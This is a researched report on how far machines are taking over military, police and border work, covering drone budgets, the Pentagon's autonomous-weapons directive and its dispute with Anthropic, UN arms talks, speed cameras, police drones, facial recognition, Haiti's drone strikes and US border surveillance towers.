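Without the anti-drone weapons and the logistics, $25.7 billion remains, slightly less than twice the 2026 figure. Some of the logistics money may go to uncrewed cargo vehicles, so the true increase is probably between twofold and fourfold. Officials requested another $21 billion for munitions, anti-drone technology and uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. That brings the total to $75 billion, the figure in the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), though a good part of it would pay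 for shooting drones down.

Congress may not provide most of this money. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), only $1 billion of DAWG's request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Smith's *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (2026) reports that Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said in June that another such bill with defence money was "not an option". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap drones.

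In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money. This is probably the same money as the $53.6 billion, since that sum was part of the reconciliation plan, though Military Times treats the two as separate.

The US Army announced in December 2025 that it would spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. It expected tens of thousands to arrive in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. Ukraine, by comparison, built nearly 2 million drones in 2024. In October Hegseth promised "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack drones "this year", which is faster than the Army's schedule unless he meant the fiscal year that had just begun.

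On 30 September Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that creating it requires legislation, but that its planners say Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The planners also set a December deadline for instructing the services on career fields for robotics, which suggests that the Pentagon expects to need a permanent workforce for these machines. The Army already has a speciality for warrant officers who teach soldiers to use robots.

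### Machines compared with pay

The Pentagon spends roughly $190 billion a year on military personnel, mostly for pay, allowances and retirement contributions. The $13.4 billion it requested for autonomous systems in 2026 was about 7% of that. If Congress granted the full $53.6 billion requested for 2027 and personnel cost $200 billion that year, the ratio would be about 27%.

The United States still spends far more on its troops than on uncrewed systems. But this gap is weak evidence of whether machines are replacing people, because drone pilots and mechanics are paid from the personnel budget and much of the "uncrewed" money would buy defences against enemy drones. Uncrewed spending could quadruple relative to personnel spending without the armed forces cutting any posts.

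A budget also doesn't show how cheap small drones are. $1 billion would buy the Army's 340,000 drones or, at an assumed $100,000 per person, employ 10,000 soldiers for a year. But an attack drone is destroyed in one successful flight, while a soldier can work all year. Better evidence would be the number of posts that units need for the same mission before and after they receive the machines, but budgets don't record that.

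### Ukraine's ground robots

President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered at least 50,000 ground robots for 2026, and the government planned for 25,000 in the first half of the year. By about midyear it had signed contracts for just over 22,000, nearly double the total for all of 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026). To reach 50,000, the ministry would have to contract for about 28,000 more in the rest of the year, about a quarter more than in the first half.

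The ministry did not say in its announcement how many of the 22,000 robots had been delivered. Ukrainian robots completed 66,300 missions in the same period, or about three for every robot contracted. Robots near Kupiansk also last about three missions, but the match is probably a coincidence, because many of the new robots had presumably not arrived yet and robots bought in 2025 must have carried out some of the missions.

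Units also choose some robots themselves, using points they earn for confirmed missions. They ordered almost 1.9 billion hryvnia worth this way in 2026. Bidochko reports that more than 200 Ukrainian manufacturers supply the robots, less than two years after the government first paid for any. She says the American procurement system, by contrast, is built to buy 40 of something over ten years. Two earlier US Army robot programmes, Future Combat Systems and the Robotic Combat Vehicle, stalled over cost or survivability.

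### Russia, China and Europe

Russia keeps much of its military budget secret, so the best evidence about its purchases comes from Ukraine's counts of the machines used against it. Ukraine's air force counted more than 6,000 long-range drones in July 2025, including decoys. Many were Gerans, Russian-built versions of the Iranian Shahed attack drone. This count shows how many drones Russia used, but not how many it ordered or has in storage. The evidence on Russia's ground robots also comes mostly from Ukraine, which counts the ones its drones hit.

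China publishes its total defence budget but no figure for uncrewed systems. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it showed uncrewed aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. The parade is good evidence that China has built these designs, but it doesn't show how many are in service or how much of the work their software does.

Most European figures come from announcements. Britain's government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems in June 2025, without saying how many machines the money would buy. The German company Helsing said in February 2025 that it would build 6,000 HX-2 attack drones for Ukraine, after an earlier order for 4,000 of another model. Both drone figures come from Helsing and describe orders, so they don't show how many drones reached Ukrainian crews.

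| Programme | Announced | Contracted | Delivered | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Replicator | "Multiple thousands" by August 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds, exact number classified | No public total |
| US Army small drones | About 340,000 over two years | No clear figure | Tens of thousands expected in 2026 | No public total |
| Ukrainian ground robots, 2026 | At least 50,000 | Over 22,000 by about midyear | No public total | 66,300 missions in the first half |
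| Russian long-range drones | No public total | No public total | No public total | Over 6,000 in July 2025, by Ukraine's count |

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

American policy allows autonomous weapons, including ones that kill people, if senior officials approve them. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to make sure commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

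The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security recounts that American diplomats said at the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and where troops use it. A gun that shoots down missiles at sea, for example, may need much less supervision than a drone over a town. A commander can exercise the judgment in advance, when deciding where to send the weapon and what it may attack, without anyone having to control it constantly or approve each target.

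Other requirements are more concrete. The services must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who tries to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off, and designers must protect it from tampering by unauthorised people. Anyone who uses it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

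Most new autonomous weapons also go through two senior reviews. The undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. The undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for acquisition and the vice chairman must then approve it before troops receive it. A substantial change to an approved weapon's software, targets or mission can require both reviews again.

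Several kinds of weapon are exempt from these reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against incoming objects such as missiles. A single drone that picks its own targets would therefore normally need approval from the senior officials, while 100 drones that attack targets chosen by one person would not.

Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, and says it knows of no report to the contrary. But the Pentagon has not said so directly, and some of its projects could lead to such weapons. One of these projects, Whiplash, is developing autonomous armed jet skis.

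### Changes in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. The document is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter says that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", but that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems.

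The chapter is a forecast and doesn't authorise any weapon. A Pentagon official who was asked about it said that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. The official presumably meant newer AI software rather than the Navy's close-in guns. If the military adopted the chapter's arrangement for strikes, software would make a larger share of the decisions.

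The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, then ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. It also requires a review every year. No new text appears to have become public by early December, although the department may have issued one without releasing it. The memorandum doesn't specify whether the update should loosen the rules, but it calls for both faster adoption of AI and systems that people can control.

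Directive 3000.09 is a policy rather than a law, so the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without Congress. Hegseth asked for rules of this kind in October, when he told a panel, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away." He was asking about obstacles to new technology in general and did not name the directive.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed partly over whether a supplier could forbid uses that the government's own rules allow. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's AI for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

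Law professor Michael Dorf argues in *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (Dorf on Law) that autonomous weapons would do so little to protect civilians under present conditions that using them would probably violate international law. If so, "any lawful purpose" already excluded them. Dorf says Anthropic still needed an exception for autonomous weapons because it didn't trust the Pentagon to interpret the law correctly.

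A simpler explanation is that the two sides' rules differ. Directive 3000.09 permits an autonomous weapon once officials have approved it, and the Pentagon would then consider its use lawful. Anthropic's exception would still have ruled out its AI for that weapon. The dispute shows that the Pentagon was unwilling to let a supplier rule out such a weapon, but not that it was about to field one.

Trump's June memorandum turned that position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) describes this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Armies have good reason to want weapons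 that a supplier can't switch off during a war, but the rule also leaves fewer people able to stop a misuse of the system by refusing.

### The talks in Geneva

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to agree on a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

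A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but with a decision to spend two more years developing an "instrument", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. The group had already reached consensus on possible elements of such an instrument, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

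*UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations, but a majority there cannot force the convention's members to begin them.

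The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly or have effects users can't predict, and restrictions on the rest. Any binding protocol the talks produce would apply only to the countries that accept it.

### How many machines may one person command?

None of these rules, including Directive 3000.09 and the law of war, limits how many armed machines one person may command. The law of war applies to attacks, whoever or whatever carries them out, and requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

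The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" could in some cases imply a limit on how many weapons one person controls. If one operator had to approve 500 strikes in a minute, a reviewer could reasonably conclude that he wasn't exercising any judgment. But the reviewer could accept 500 drones if a commander had set their targets and area in advance. The reviewer would be assessing whether the weapons are likely to hit the wrong targets, not whether one person should command so much force.

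Manufacturers promote systems that let one person control many machines. Anduril advertises "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". Armies that are short of operators want this too.

The US Congress authorises the size of each military service every year, so a president who wanted another 100,000 troops would have to ask for them. Congress sets no similar limit on drones and controls their number mainly through the budget. The Army pays about $2,900 for a small drone, so 100,000 of them would cost $290 million, or about 0.03% of a trillion-dollar budget.

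The rules also have gaps within a country's borders. Directive 3000.09 covers the American military wherever it operates. But the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, and that the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control. The convention under which governments are negotiating in Geneva doesn't apply to riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict.

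## How much police work do machines do?

Machines do much of the watching in policing but very little of the work of physically restraining people. In England and Wales, cameras detect almost all speeding offences, but a police officer has to make every arrest that follows a facial recognition alert. Police have also killed people with robots and drones, though on a large scale only in Haiti. Public evidence suggests that a person controlled the machine each time.

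### Traffic cameras

Speeding is one of the easiest offences to automate because the limit is a number and every car has a plate that identifies it. A roadside camera measures a car's speed and photographs the plate. The police look up the registered keeper and post a notice, and the keeper has to say who was driving. The driver then usually pays a fine or takes a course without meeting an officer.

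The Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2026) counts 2,536,194 speeding offences in England and Wales in 2024, excluding London, and cameras detected 98% of them. Cameras also detected 62% of about 104,000 other offences, such as ignoring traffic signs. In total, cameras detected about 87% of the 2.9 million motoring offences in the count, which leaves out dangerous driving, drink-driving and other offences too serious for a fixed penalty.

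These percentages show how the police detected the offences, not how many penalties software issued without a person's approval. The force decides whether each case is suitable for a fixed penalty or another outcome. About half the drivers took a course, 37% received a fixed penalty and 12% faced court action. The share of offences detected with no one at the roadside is also a little lower than 98%, because some cameras need an operator there. Dorset Police, for example, count mobile cameras, which staff typically run from a parked van, as "automatic camera activation".

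Staff have decisions to make because cameras take no account of mitigating factors, according to guidance from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC). But staff can't catch every error from a photograph and a speed reading. CIHT's *Speed cameras* cites a BBC report that National Highways, which runs England's motorways, found 2,650 wrongful camera activations since 2021. The cameras and the variable speed signs were out of sync, so a photograph could show a car breaking a limit that its driver had not yet seen.

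Automatic detection can also produce more cases than people can handle. Forces outside London cancelled about 490,000 cases in 2024, 60% more than in 2019. They couldn't identify some drivers, and some forces told the Home Office that the courts lacked the capacity to take low-priority cases within the six-month limit. London's police cancelled 37% of theirs.

Cameras may have replaced some traffic officers. Between 2011 and 2024, recorded speeding offences outside London rose by roughly three quarters, while other motoring offences fell by 40%. Police more often have to spot those other offences in person, such as holding a phone while driving. To catch a drink-driver, an officer still has to stop the car and give the driver a breath test. The 26 forces with comparable data carried out 167,095 breath tests in 2024, almost exactly as many as in 2023.

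### Drones sent to emergency calls

In a "drone as first responder" programme, a police department keeps drones in docks around a city and sends one when somebody calls the emergency number. *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?* (Karp, 2026) describes drones that wait on rooftops so they can arrive before officers do. Typically, a call-taker records the address and a pilot in a control room launches the nearest drone. Software can fly it there while the pilot prepares to operate the camera. Officers on their way to the call also see the video. If the caller reported a man with a gun but the camera shows him holding a cigarette lighter, the officers can slow down or turn back.

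Nobody appears to have published a count of the American departments running such programmes in 2026. The closest figure comes from EFF, a digital-rights group, which found that more than 1,000 public safety agencies had the necessary waivers by February 2026. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved only about 50 waivers between 2018 and 2024, according to NationGraph's *A Police Drone Can Reach a 911 Call in 64 Seconds*. The FAA simplified the application in April 2025 and, according to its *Drone Debrief*, issued more than 950 waivers in the next eight months.

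The count of agencies with waivers includes fire departments and may include agencies that have not bought any drones yet. The United States has about 17,500 state and local police agencies, so probably fewer than 6% of them have a drone-as-first-responder programme. Motorola Solutions' *The rise of Drone as First Responder (DFR)* gives a much larger figure, about 6,000, but that covers police drone programmes of every kind.

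Chula Vista, a California city near the Mexican border, pioneered the practice in 2018. According to TacLink C2's *How drones are transforming public safety*, in about a quarter of the calls the drone provides enough information that the department sends no officer. TacLink sells drone software, so it has a reason to choose a flattering example. In Los Angeles, a six-month pilot program logged 3,000 flights and handled 10% of its calls without sending an officer. NationGraph also reports a figure of 41% for a department it doesn't name.

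All three figures are shares of the calls to which the department sent a drone, a small part of all the calls it receives. They also depend on which calls the department chooses. A department that sends drones mainly to vague reports of suspicious people will close more calls this way than one that sends them to robberies.

Drones saved little police work in Los Angeles. If each flight answered one call, they closed about 300 calls in six months. If each of those calls would otherwise have occupied two officers for an hour, the pilot saved about 600 hours of work, which is less than one full-time officer works in six months. People also still had to fly the drones. Las Vegas has a bigger programme and expects 20,000 flights in 2026. Even if its drones closed calls at Chula Vista's rate, they would save the work of only about six full-time officers under the same assumptions.

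Drones may be more valuable for reaching a scene quickly and showing it to officers before they arrive than for closing calls. A drone can close a call only if nobody at the scene needs to be helped, questioned or arrested.

### Facial recognition in Britain

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police uses it more than any other British force. Its watchlist includes about 17,000 people, mostly using photographs taken in custody, according to The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. Software turns each passing face into a set of measurements and alerts an officer if they closely match those of someone on the list. The officer compares the pictures and decides whether to have the person stopped.

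The Straits Times reported on one operation in Victoria, in central London, in 2026. The first alert led officers to a man. They questioned him briefly and let him go because the alert related to court-imposed restrictions rather than an arrest warrant. After a second alert about half an hour later, two officers stopped a man in a grey hoodie, handcuffed him and waited by the road for a van to take him into custody. The software picked out both men, but people decided what to do and did all the physical work.

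| Operation | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests by officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Met's fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| British Transport Police at London stations, February to July 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

The arrests in the first row come from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, and the Croydon figures from Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The Met made about one arrest for every 3,000 faces scanned. The transport police scanned half a million people and got one alert, which was wrong. That trial used nearly 100 hours of police time and cost more than £320,000, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The difference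 in results probably has much to do with who was on the watchlists and where the cameras were.

The Met gives its false alert rate as 0.0003% of the faces scanned, which is so low partly because hardly anyone who walks past is on the watchlist. The share of alerts that are false is a better measure of how far officers can trust them. Each arrest presumably followed an alert, so the Met must have had at least 972 alerts, of which no more than about 1% were false.

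A false match can lead police to detain the wrong person even when a human checks it. In 2024 Met officers detained Shaun Thompson, who works to prevent knife crime, after the system misidentified him. The Met says it has never arrested anybody because of a false alert. Thompson challenged the force's use of the technology in the High Court and lost in April 2026.

Fixed cameras need fewer staff than the vans the Met has mostly used. Biometric Update's *Bedroq wins £263K contract for Met Police fixed facial recognition cameras* notes that officers have to staff the vans but can monitor Croydon's lamp-post cameras remotely. But the Met said it would switch the cameras on only when officers were nearby to act on the alerts, according to Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*. The pilot produced an arrest about every 35 minutes, or roughly seven in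 each four-hour operation, and each arrest then occupied several people.

The cameras also do work that officers could not do, since nobody can remember 17,000 faces. Because they find people the police would otherwise have missed, the police need more officers to make arrests. The Met first used the system at a protest in May 2026, during an anti-immigration march. The government plans a law on police facial recognition and a regulator with the power to pause its use, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

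### Patrol robots

New York's police tried a patrol robot in the Times Square subway station from September 2023. The Knightscope K5, a wheeled machine weighing about 180 kilograms, carried cameras and a button that connected passengers to a person. Mayor Eric Adams pointed out that it cost the city about $9 an hour, less than the minimum wage. But officers accompanied the robot on its rounds, so the city paid the $9 on top of their wages. The robot also couldn't use stairs. The police ended the trial in early 2024.

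Chinese police have shown off more ambitious robots. In December 2024, videos from the eastern city of Wenzhou showed a ball-shaped robot rolling along a shopping street beside officers. Its maker says it can chase suspects and fire a net. In early 2025, a humanoid robot walked with police in Shenzhen and waved at passers-by. Both were demonstrations in which officers surrounded the robots, and neither robot is known to have caught anyone.

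The machines used for more routine police work do simpler jobs. Wheeled robots patrol some Chinese stations and airports, where they take video and play recorded announcements. In Hangzhou, a robot has stood at a road junction since late 2025, making hand signals in time with the traffic lights and telling scooter riders to wear helmets. A fixed camera and a loudspeaker could do most of this work. Chinese state media are the main source for these deployments, and they rarely mention how many officers work alongside the robots.

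### Force by remote control

American police first deliberately killed someone with a robot in Dallas in July 2016. Micah Johnson had shot and killed five officers and was holding out in a college building. After hours of negotiation failed, the police attached about half a kilogram of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it to the other side of a wall from him and detonated the charge. Using the robot meant that officers did not have to walk towards an armed man, but it was not autonomous. The police chief approved the plan, and officers controlled the robot throughout.

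In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let the police use robots to kill in extreme cases, if a senior officer approved. The board reversed its decision a week later, after protests. Both votes concerned remotely operated robots that the police already owned, mostly for examining suspected bombs.

Some forces have used drones against crowds. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinian demonstrators at the Gaza fence in 2018, and police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same to farmers marching towards Delhi in February 2024. Some farmers flew kites to bring the drones down. Tear gas from a drone can drive people away for a few minutes, but they can come back when it clears. In Haryana, concrete barriers and lines of police kept the road closed.

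### Haiti's armed drones

Haiti's government has gone much further. Since 1 March 2025, a government task force has used quadcopters carrying explosives to attack the gangs that control most of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026) counts at least 1,243 people killed and 738 injured in 141 drone operations up to 21 January 2026. The dead included 17 children, and 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to criminal groups. Over 40% of the deaths came in the last seven weeks of the count.

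Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé set up the task force, which works with Vectus Global, a private military company led by Blackwater founder Erik Prince. The US State Department licensed Vectus to export its services. IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that Vectus sent nearly 200 people to Haiti on a one-year contract and that the task force operates outside the normal oversight of the national police.

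Accounts differ on who flies the drones. The Rio Times' *Port-au-Prince Hears Blasts, Drones Reported* (2026) describes the task force as a special police unit that operates them, while Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026) says the foreign contractors carry out the campaign. Either way, people appear to choose the targets. Controllers follow suspects on live video, according to The Straits Times' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians*, and none of the three articles mentions software that selects targets.

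If Human Rights Watch's count is right, about 95% of those killed belonged to gangs, which is a very high proportion for explosions in crowded neighbourhoods. The differing counts for one strike show how uncertain such classifications are. In September 2025 a drone exploded in the Simon Pelé district, where a gang was handing out gifts to children. Human Rights Watch found that it killed ten people who were not in criminal groups, nine of them children. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, counted 15 civilians, including eight children, as quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026). Relatives of victims and gang members told Il Post that the campaign has killed hundreds of civilians. The gang members have a reason to say so, but officials have published no evidence that would settle the matter.

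BINUH, the United Nations office in Haiti, publishes quarterly figures. The 2026 figures come from Small Wars Journal, ABC Color's *Más de 1.400 personas fueron asesinadas en Haití entre abril y junio* (2026) and Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026).

| 2026 | People killed by all sides | Security operations' share of killed and injured | People apparently outside gangs whom explosive drones killed or injured |
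|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 1,642 | Over 69% | 69 |
| April–June | Over 1,400 | Over 40% | 9 |
| July–September | 1,167 | Over half | 14 |

Security operations include police raids on the ground, so the table doesn't show how many people drones killed in total. The number of bystanders hit by drones fell sharply after March. The task force may have launched fewer strikes or chosen its targets more carefully, or investigators may have learned about fewer of the victims. The strikes have continued, and Haitian news outlets reported further ones in the Martissant district in November.

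The UN human rights chief said in October 2025 that the strikes were disproportionate and likely unlawful. A later report from his office said they "could be characterized as targeted killings", which would violate human rights law. In February 2026 BINUH said it had no indication that anybody was investigating the deaths and injuries.

The drones have made it harder for gangs to operate. The Global Initiative reported in March that gang leaders had to keep moving and could mount fewer attacks in daylight, but that no major leader had been killed or arrested. In the Bel Air district, police were going door to door with drone support. Security forces drove the gangs out of Bel Air and La Saline early in the year, but gang members gradually returned, according to Global Issues. The government still needs people to hold the territory it takes, and many of them are now foreign. More than 2,000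 Salvadoran soldiers operate in Port-au-Prince, according to Infobae's *El informe de la ONU sobre Haití* (2026).

### Police numbers and the jobs that have lost people

Police headcounts show no sign that machines are replacing officers in large numbers. England and Wales had the equivalent of about 144,000 full-time officers in 2010, 122,000 in 2018 and just over 146,000 in 2025. The government cut police budgets after 2010 and later paid for 20,000 new recruits, which explains most of the fall and the recovery. Cameras detected increasing numbers of speeding drivers both while officer numbers fell and while they recovered.

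The United States had about 765,000 sworn state and local officers in 2008 and 788,000 in 2018. Surveys by the American Police Executive Research Forum found that departments lost about 5% of their officers between 2020 and 2023, mainly through resignations, retirements and weak recruitment, before numbers began to recover. The number of officers in Los Angeles fell from about 10,000 to fewer than 9,000 over roughly the same period, before the city's drone pilot programme could have affected staffing.

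Haiti officially has only about 13,000 police officers for nearly 12 million people, and its drones mostly do work that the state never had enough officers to do.

London's Metropolitan Police is the clearest case of a force adding machines while losing people. According to a Computer Weekly headline, the Met was massively expanding facial recognition as it prepared to lose 1,700 officers and staff because of budget cuts. The cameras may therefore help the force cope with a reduction it would have made anyway. In June 2026 the Met announced that it would extend its use of facial recognition and drones (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026).

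Even a job that machines have almost entirely taken over may be too small to show up in the totals. Suppose an officer could stop ten speeding drivers a shift and worked 200 shifts a year. Catching the 2.5 million speeding drivers that cameras detected outside London would then take about 1,240 officers, or roughly 1% of the police in those areas. No government would have hired that many officers for this work, so the cameras must have replaced fewer.

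Roadside speed enforcement clearly needs fewer people than it used to, and fixed cameras are beginning to replace the crews of facial recognition vans. Drones save some officers from travelling to calls where they aren't needed. None of these jobs requires anyone to be overpowered. Speeding fines work by post because most drivers cooperate. Of those who received penalty points with their fixed penalty in 2024, 97% had already paid when the Home Office collected its data.

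Machines have not replaced officers in the same way in arrest, detention and crowd control, because this work involves people who may resist. Officers have to hold a suspect, search him for weapons and take him to a cell, where somebody must check that he is still alive. They sometimes have to decide within seconds whether a person is reaching into a pocket for a phone or a knife, and use just enough force to stop him. The armed machines that police now have can injure or kill a suspect, but they can't take him into custody.

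## How much border guarding do machines do?

Machines do much of the watching on some borders, but guards still have to stop the people the machines find. The best-documented equipment is on the American border with Mexico, where the government has added hundreds of automated towers and is also hiring more agents. Israel's barrier around Gaza shows the danger of relying on such equipment while keeping fewer soldiers nearby.

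### How a surveillance tower works

An autonomous surveillance tower is a mast with a radar, cameras and a computer. According to *Autonomous surveillance towers along the southwest border*, by U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the radar on the agency's towers scans the ground for movement, the tower turns a camera towards anything that moves, and software analyses the picture to identify it. If the software identifies a person or a vehicle, the system alerts an agent of the Border Patrol, the part of CBP that guards the land between official crossings. The agent makes the final judgment about what the object is and whether it is a threat, according to Construction Dive.

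After a tower detects someone, a person has to go there. If a man is walking at three miles an hour and the nearest patrol is an hour away, he could be anywhere in an area of about 28 square miles by the time it arrives. The tower can narrow this area by tracking him, but it loses sight of him if he walks behind a ridge.

The towers carry no weapons, so only their watching is autonomous. As with the Maven targeting software, nobody checks what the system filters out, such as movements it has classified as cattle.

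People are bad at watching borders because almost nothing happens. Government Technology's *Authorities Deploy AI Surveillance Towers Near San Diego* describes the older arrangement, in which one agent watches nearly a dozen monitors showing hundreds of miles of desert. In 2006 the governor of Texas spent $5 million on border cameras and invited the public to watch the footage online. Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026) reports that the audience steadily shrank.

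### The towers on American borders

The United States had 803 surveillance towers on its borders around the end of 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office's *DHS Annual Assessment*. Some of these are older camera towers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has counted at least 585 autonomous towers along the Mexican border. Customs and Border Protection had 60 in July 2020, according to Defense Daily, so the number has grown roughly tenfold in six years.

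CBP doesn't appear to publish the total length of border that the towers cover. General Dynamics, one of the suppliers, says its 203 towers cover 566 miles of the northern and southern borders. That is an average of 2.8 miles each, although the company says a single tower can monitor six to ten miles. The average may be lower because the towers' views overlap or hills block them. Fortune (2026) reports that the Mexican border is about 2,000 miles long and that the government plans to use towers and ground sensors instead of a wall on roughly 535 miles of it, where the terrain is rugged.

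The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a 2025 budget law, paid for many more towers. CBP officials told GAO that they expected about $1 billion for them. Government Technology reports that the law directed $6 billion to towers, but U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025) provides $6.168 billion for a long list that also includes drug scanners, aircraft and biometric checks. CBP plans to have 2,300 towers by March 2034, and the 1,497 new ones will mostly watch coasts and the sea, not the desert.

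The law also bars CBP from spending this money on towers along either land border unless it has tested and accepted them as autonomous. The towers must be able to identify and track objects in real time and make adjustments without continuous human control. When the law passed, only Anduril's towers qualified, according to The Intercept's *Trump’s Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril* (2025). The 2026 Secure America Act repeats the condition, Identity Week reports. In December 2025, CBP ordered more than 200 long-range towers from Anduril for $363 million, or at most about $1.8 million each, according to Defense Daily.

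### What the audits found

Government auditors have repeatedly found that CBP can't show how well its surveillance equipment works. *CBP Has Improved Southwest Border Technology, but Significant Challenges Remain* (2021), by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that the agency had deployed only about 28% of the surveillance and tunnel-detection technology it had planned. Senior agents said remote cameras had doubled what they could do by letting them see areas with little coverage. But officials also said they had too few people to make full use of the technology, and CBP had no reliable way to measure how well the equipment worked. CBP had just 46 autonomous towers at the time of the audit.

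Later findings mostly concern older towers. Internal memos showed that more than 30% of the Border Patrol's camera towers were out of order in 2024. A study funded by the department found "strong evidence" that one earlier system, the Integrated Fixed Towers, reduced the number of people agents caught. One official said that people walked around the towers. A fall in arrests near a tower could also mean that it deterred people from crossing, which would be a success. To tell the difference, CBP would have to know how many people crossed elsewhere without being seen.

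CBP officials told GAO that the older towers had become more reliable since February 2025 because of spare parts and new radars and cameras. But the programme has run since 2022 without an approved baseline for its cost and schedule. None of these audits gives the share of crossers that the autonomous towers detect and agents then catch, which is the number that matters most for replacing patrols.

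### More towers and more agents

The Border Patrol had a record 21,471 agents in spring 2026 and a goal of 25,000, according to HSToday's *U.S. Border Patrol Sets All-Time Staffing Record with More Than 21,400 Agents*. Most of the numbers below for earlier years are official figures quoted in an opinion column, Creators Syndicate's *Federal Civilian Employees in Kentucky Outnumber Border Patrol at US-Mexico Border*.

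| Year | Autonomous towers on the Mexican border | Agents nationwide | Agents on the Mexican border |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | None | 21,391 | 18,610 |
| 2017 | None | 19,437 | 16,605 |
| 2020 | 60 | About 19,700 | 16,878 |
| 2026 | At least 585 | 21,471 | No recent figure |

Most of the fall in the number of agents came before the first autonomous tower, so the towers can't have caused that part of it. Recruitment explains much of the later change in numbers. GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2024) reports that the Border Patrol met its staffing targets from 2018 to 2020, then fell short until at least early 2024 because agents left faster than it could replace them.

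The number of agents also doesn't closely follow the amount of work. In fiscal 2019 the Border Patrol made about 850,000 arrests on the Mexican border, or roughly 50 for each agent there. CBP's commissioner, Rodney Scott, testified that it made about 90,000 in 2025, which is about five per agent if the border still had around 17,000 agents. The government kept hiring, and GAO's *Northern Border Security* (2026) reports that the 2025 law funds 3,000 more Border Patrol agents. Towers could therefore be reducing the need for agents without reducing their number.

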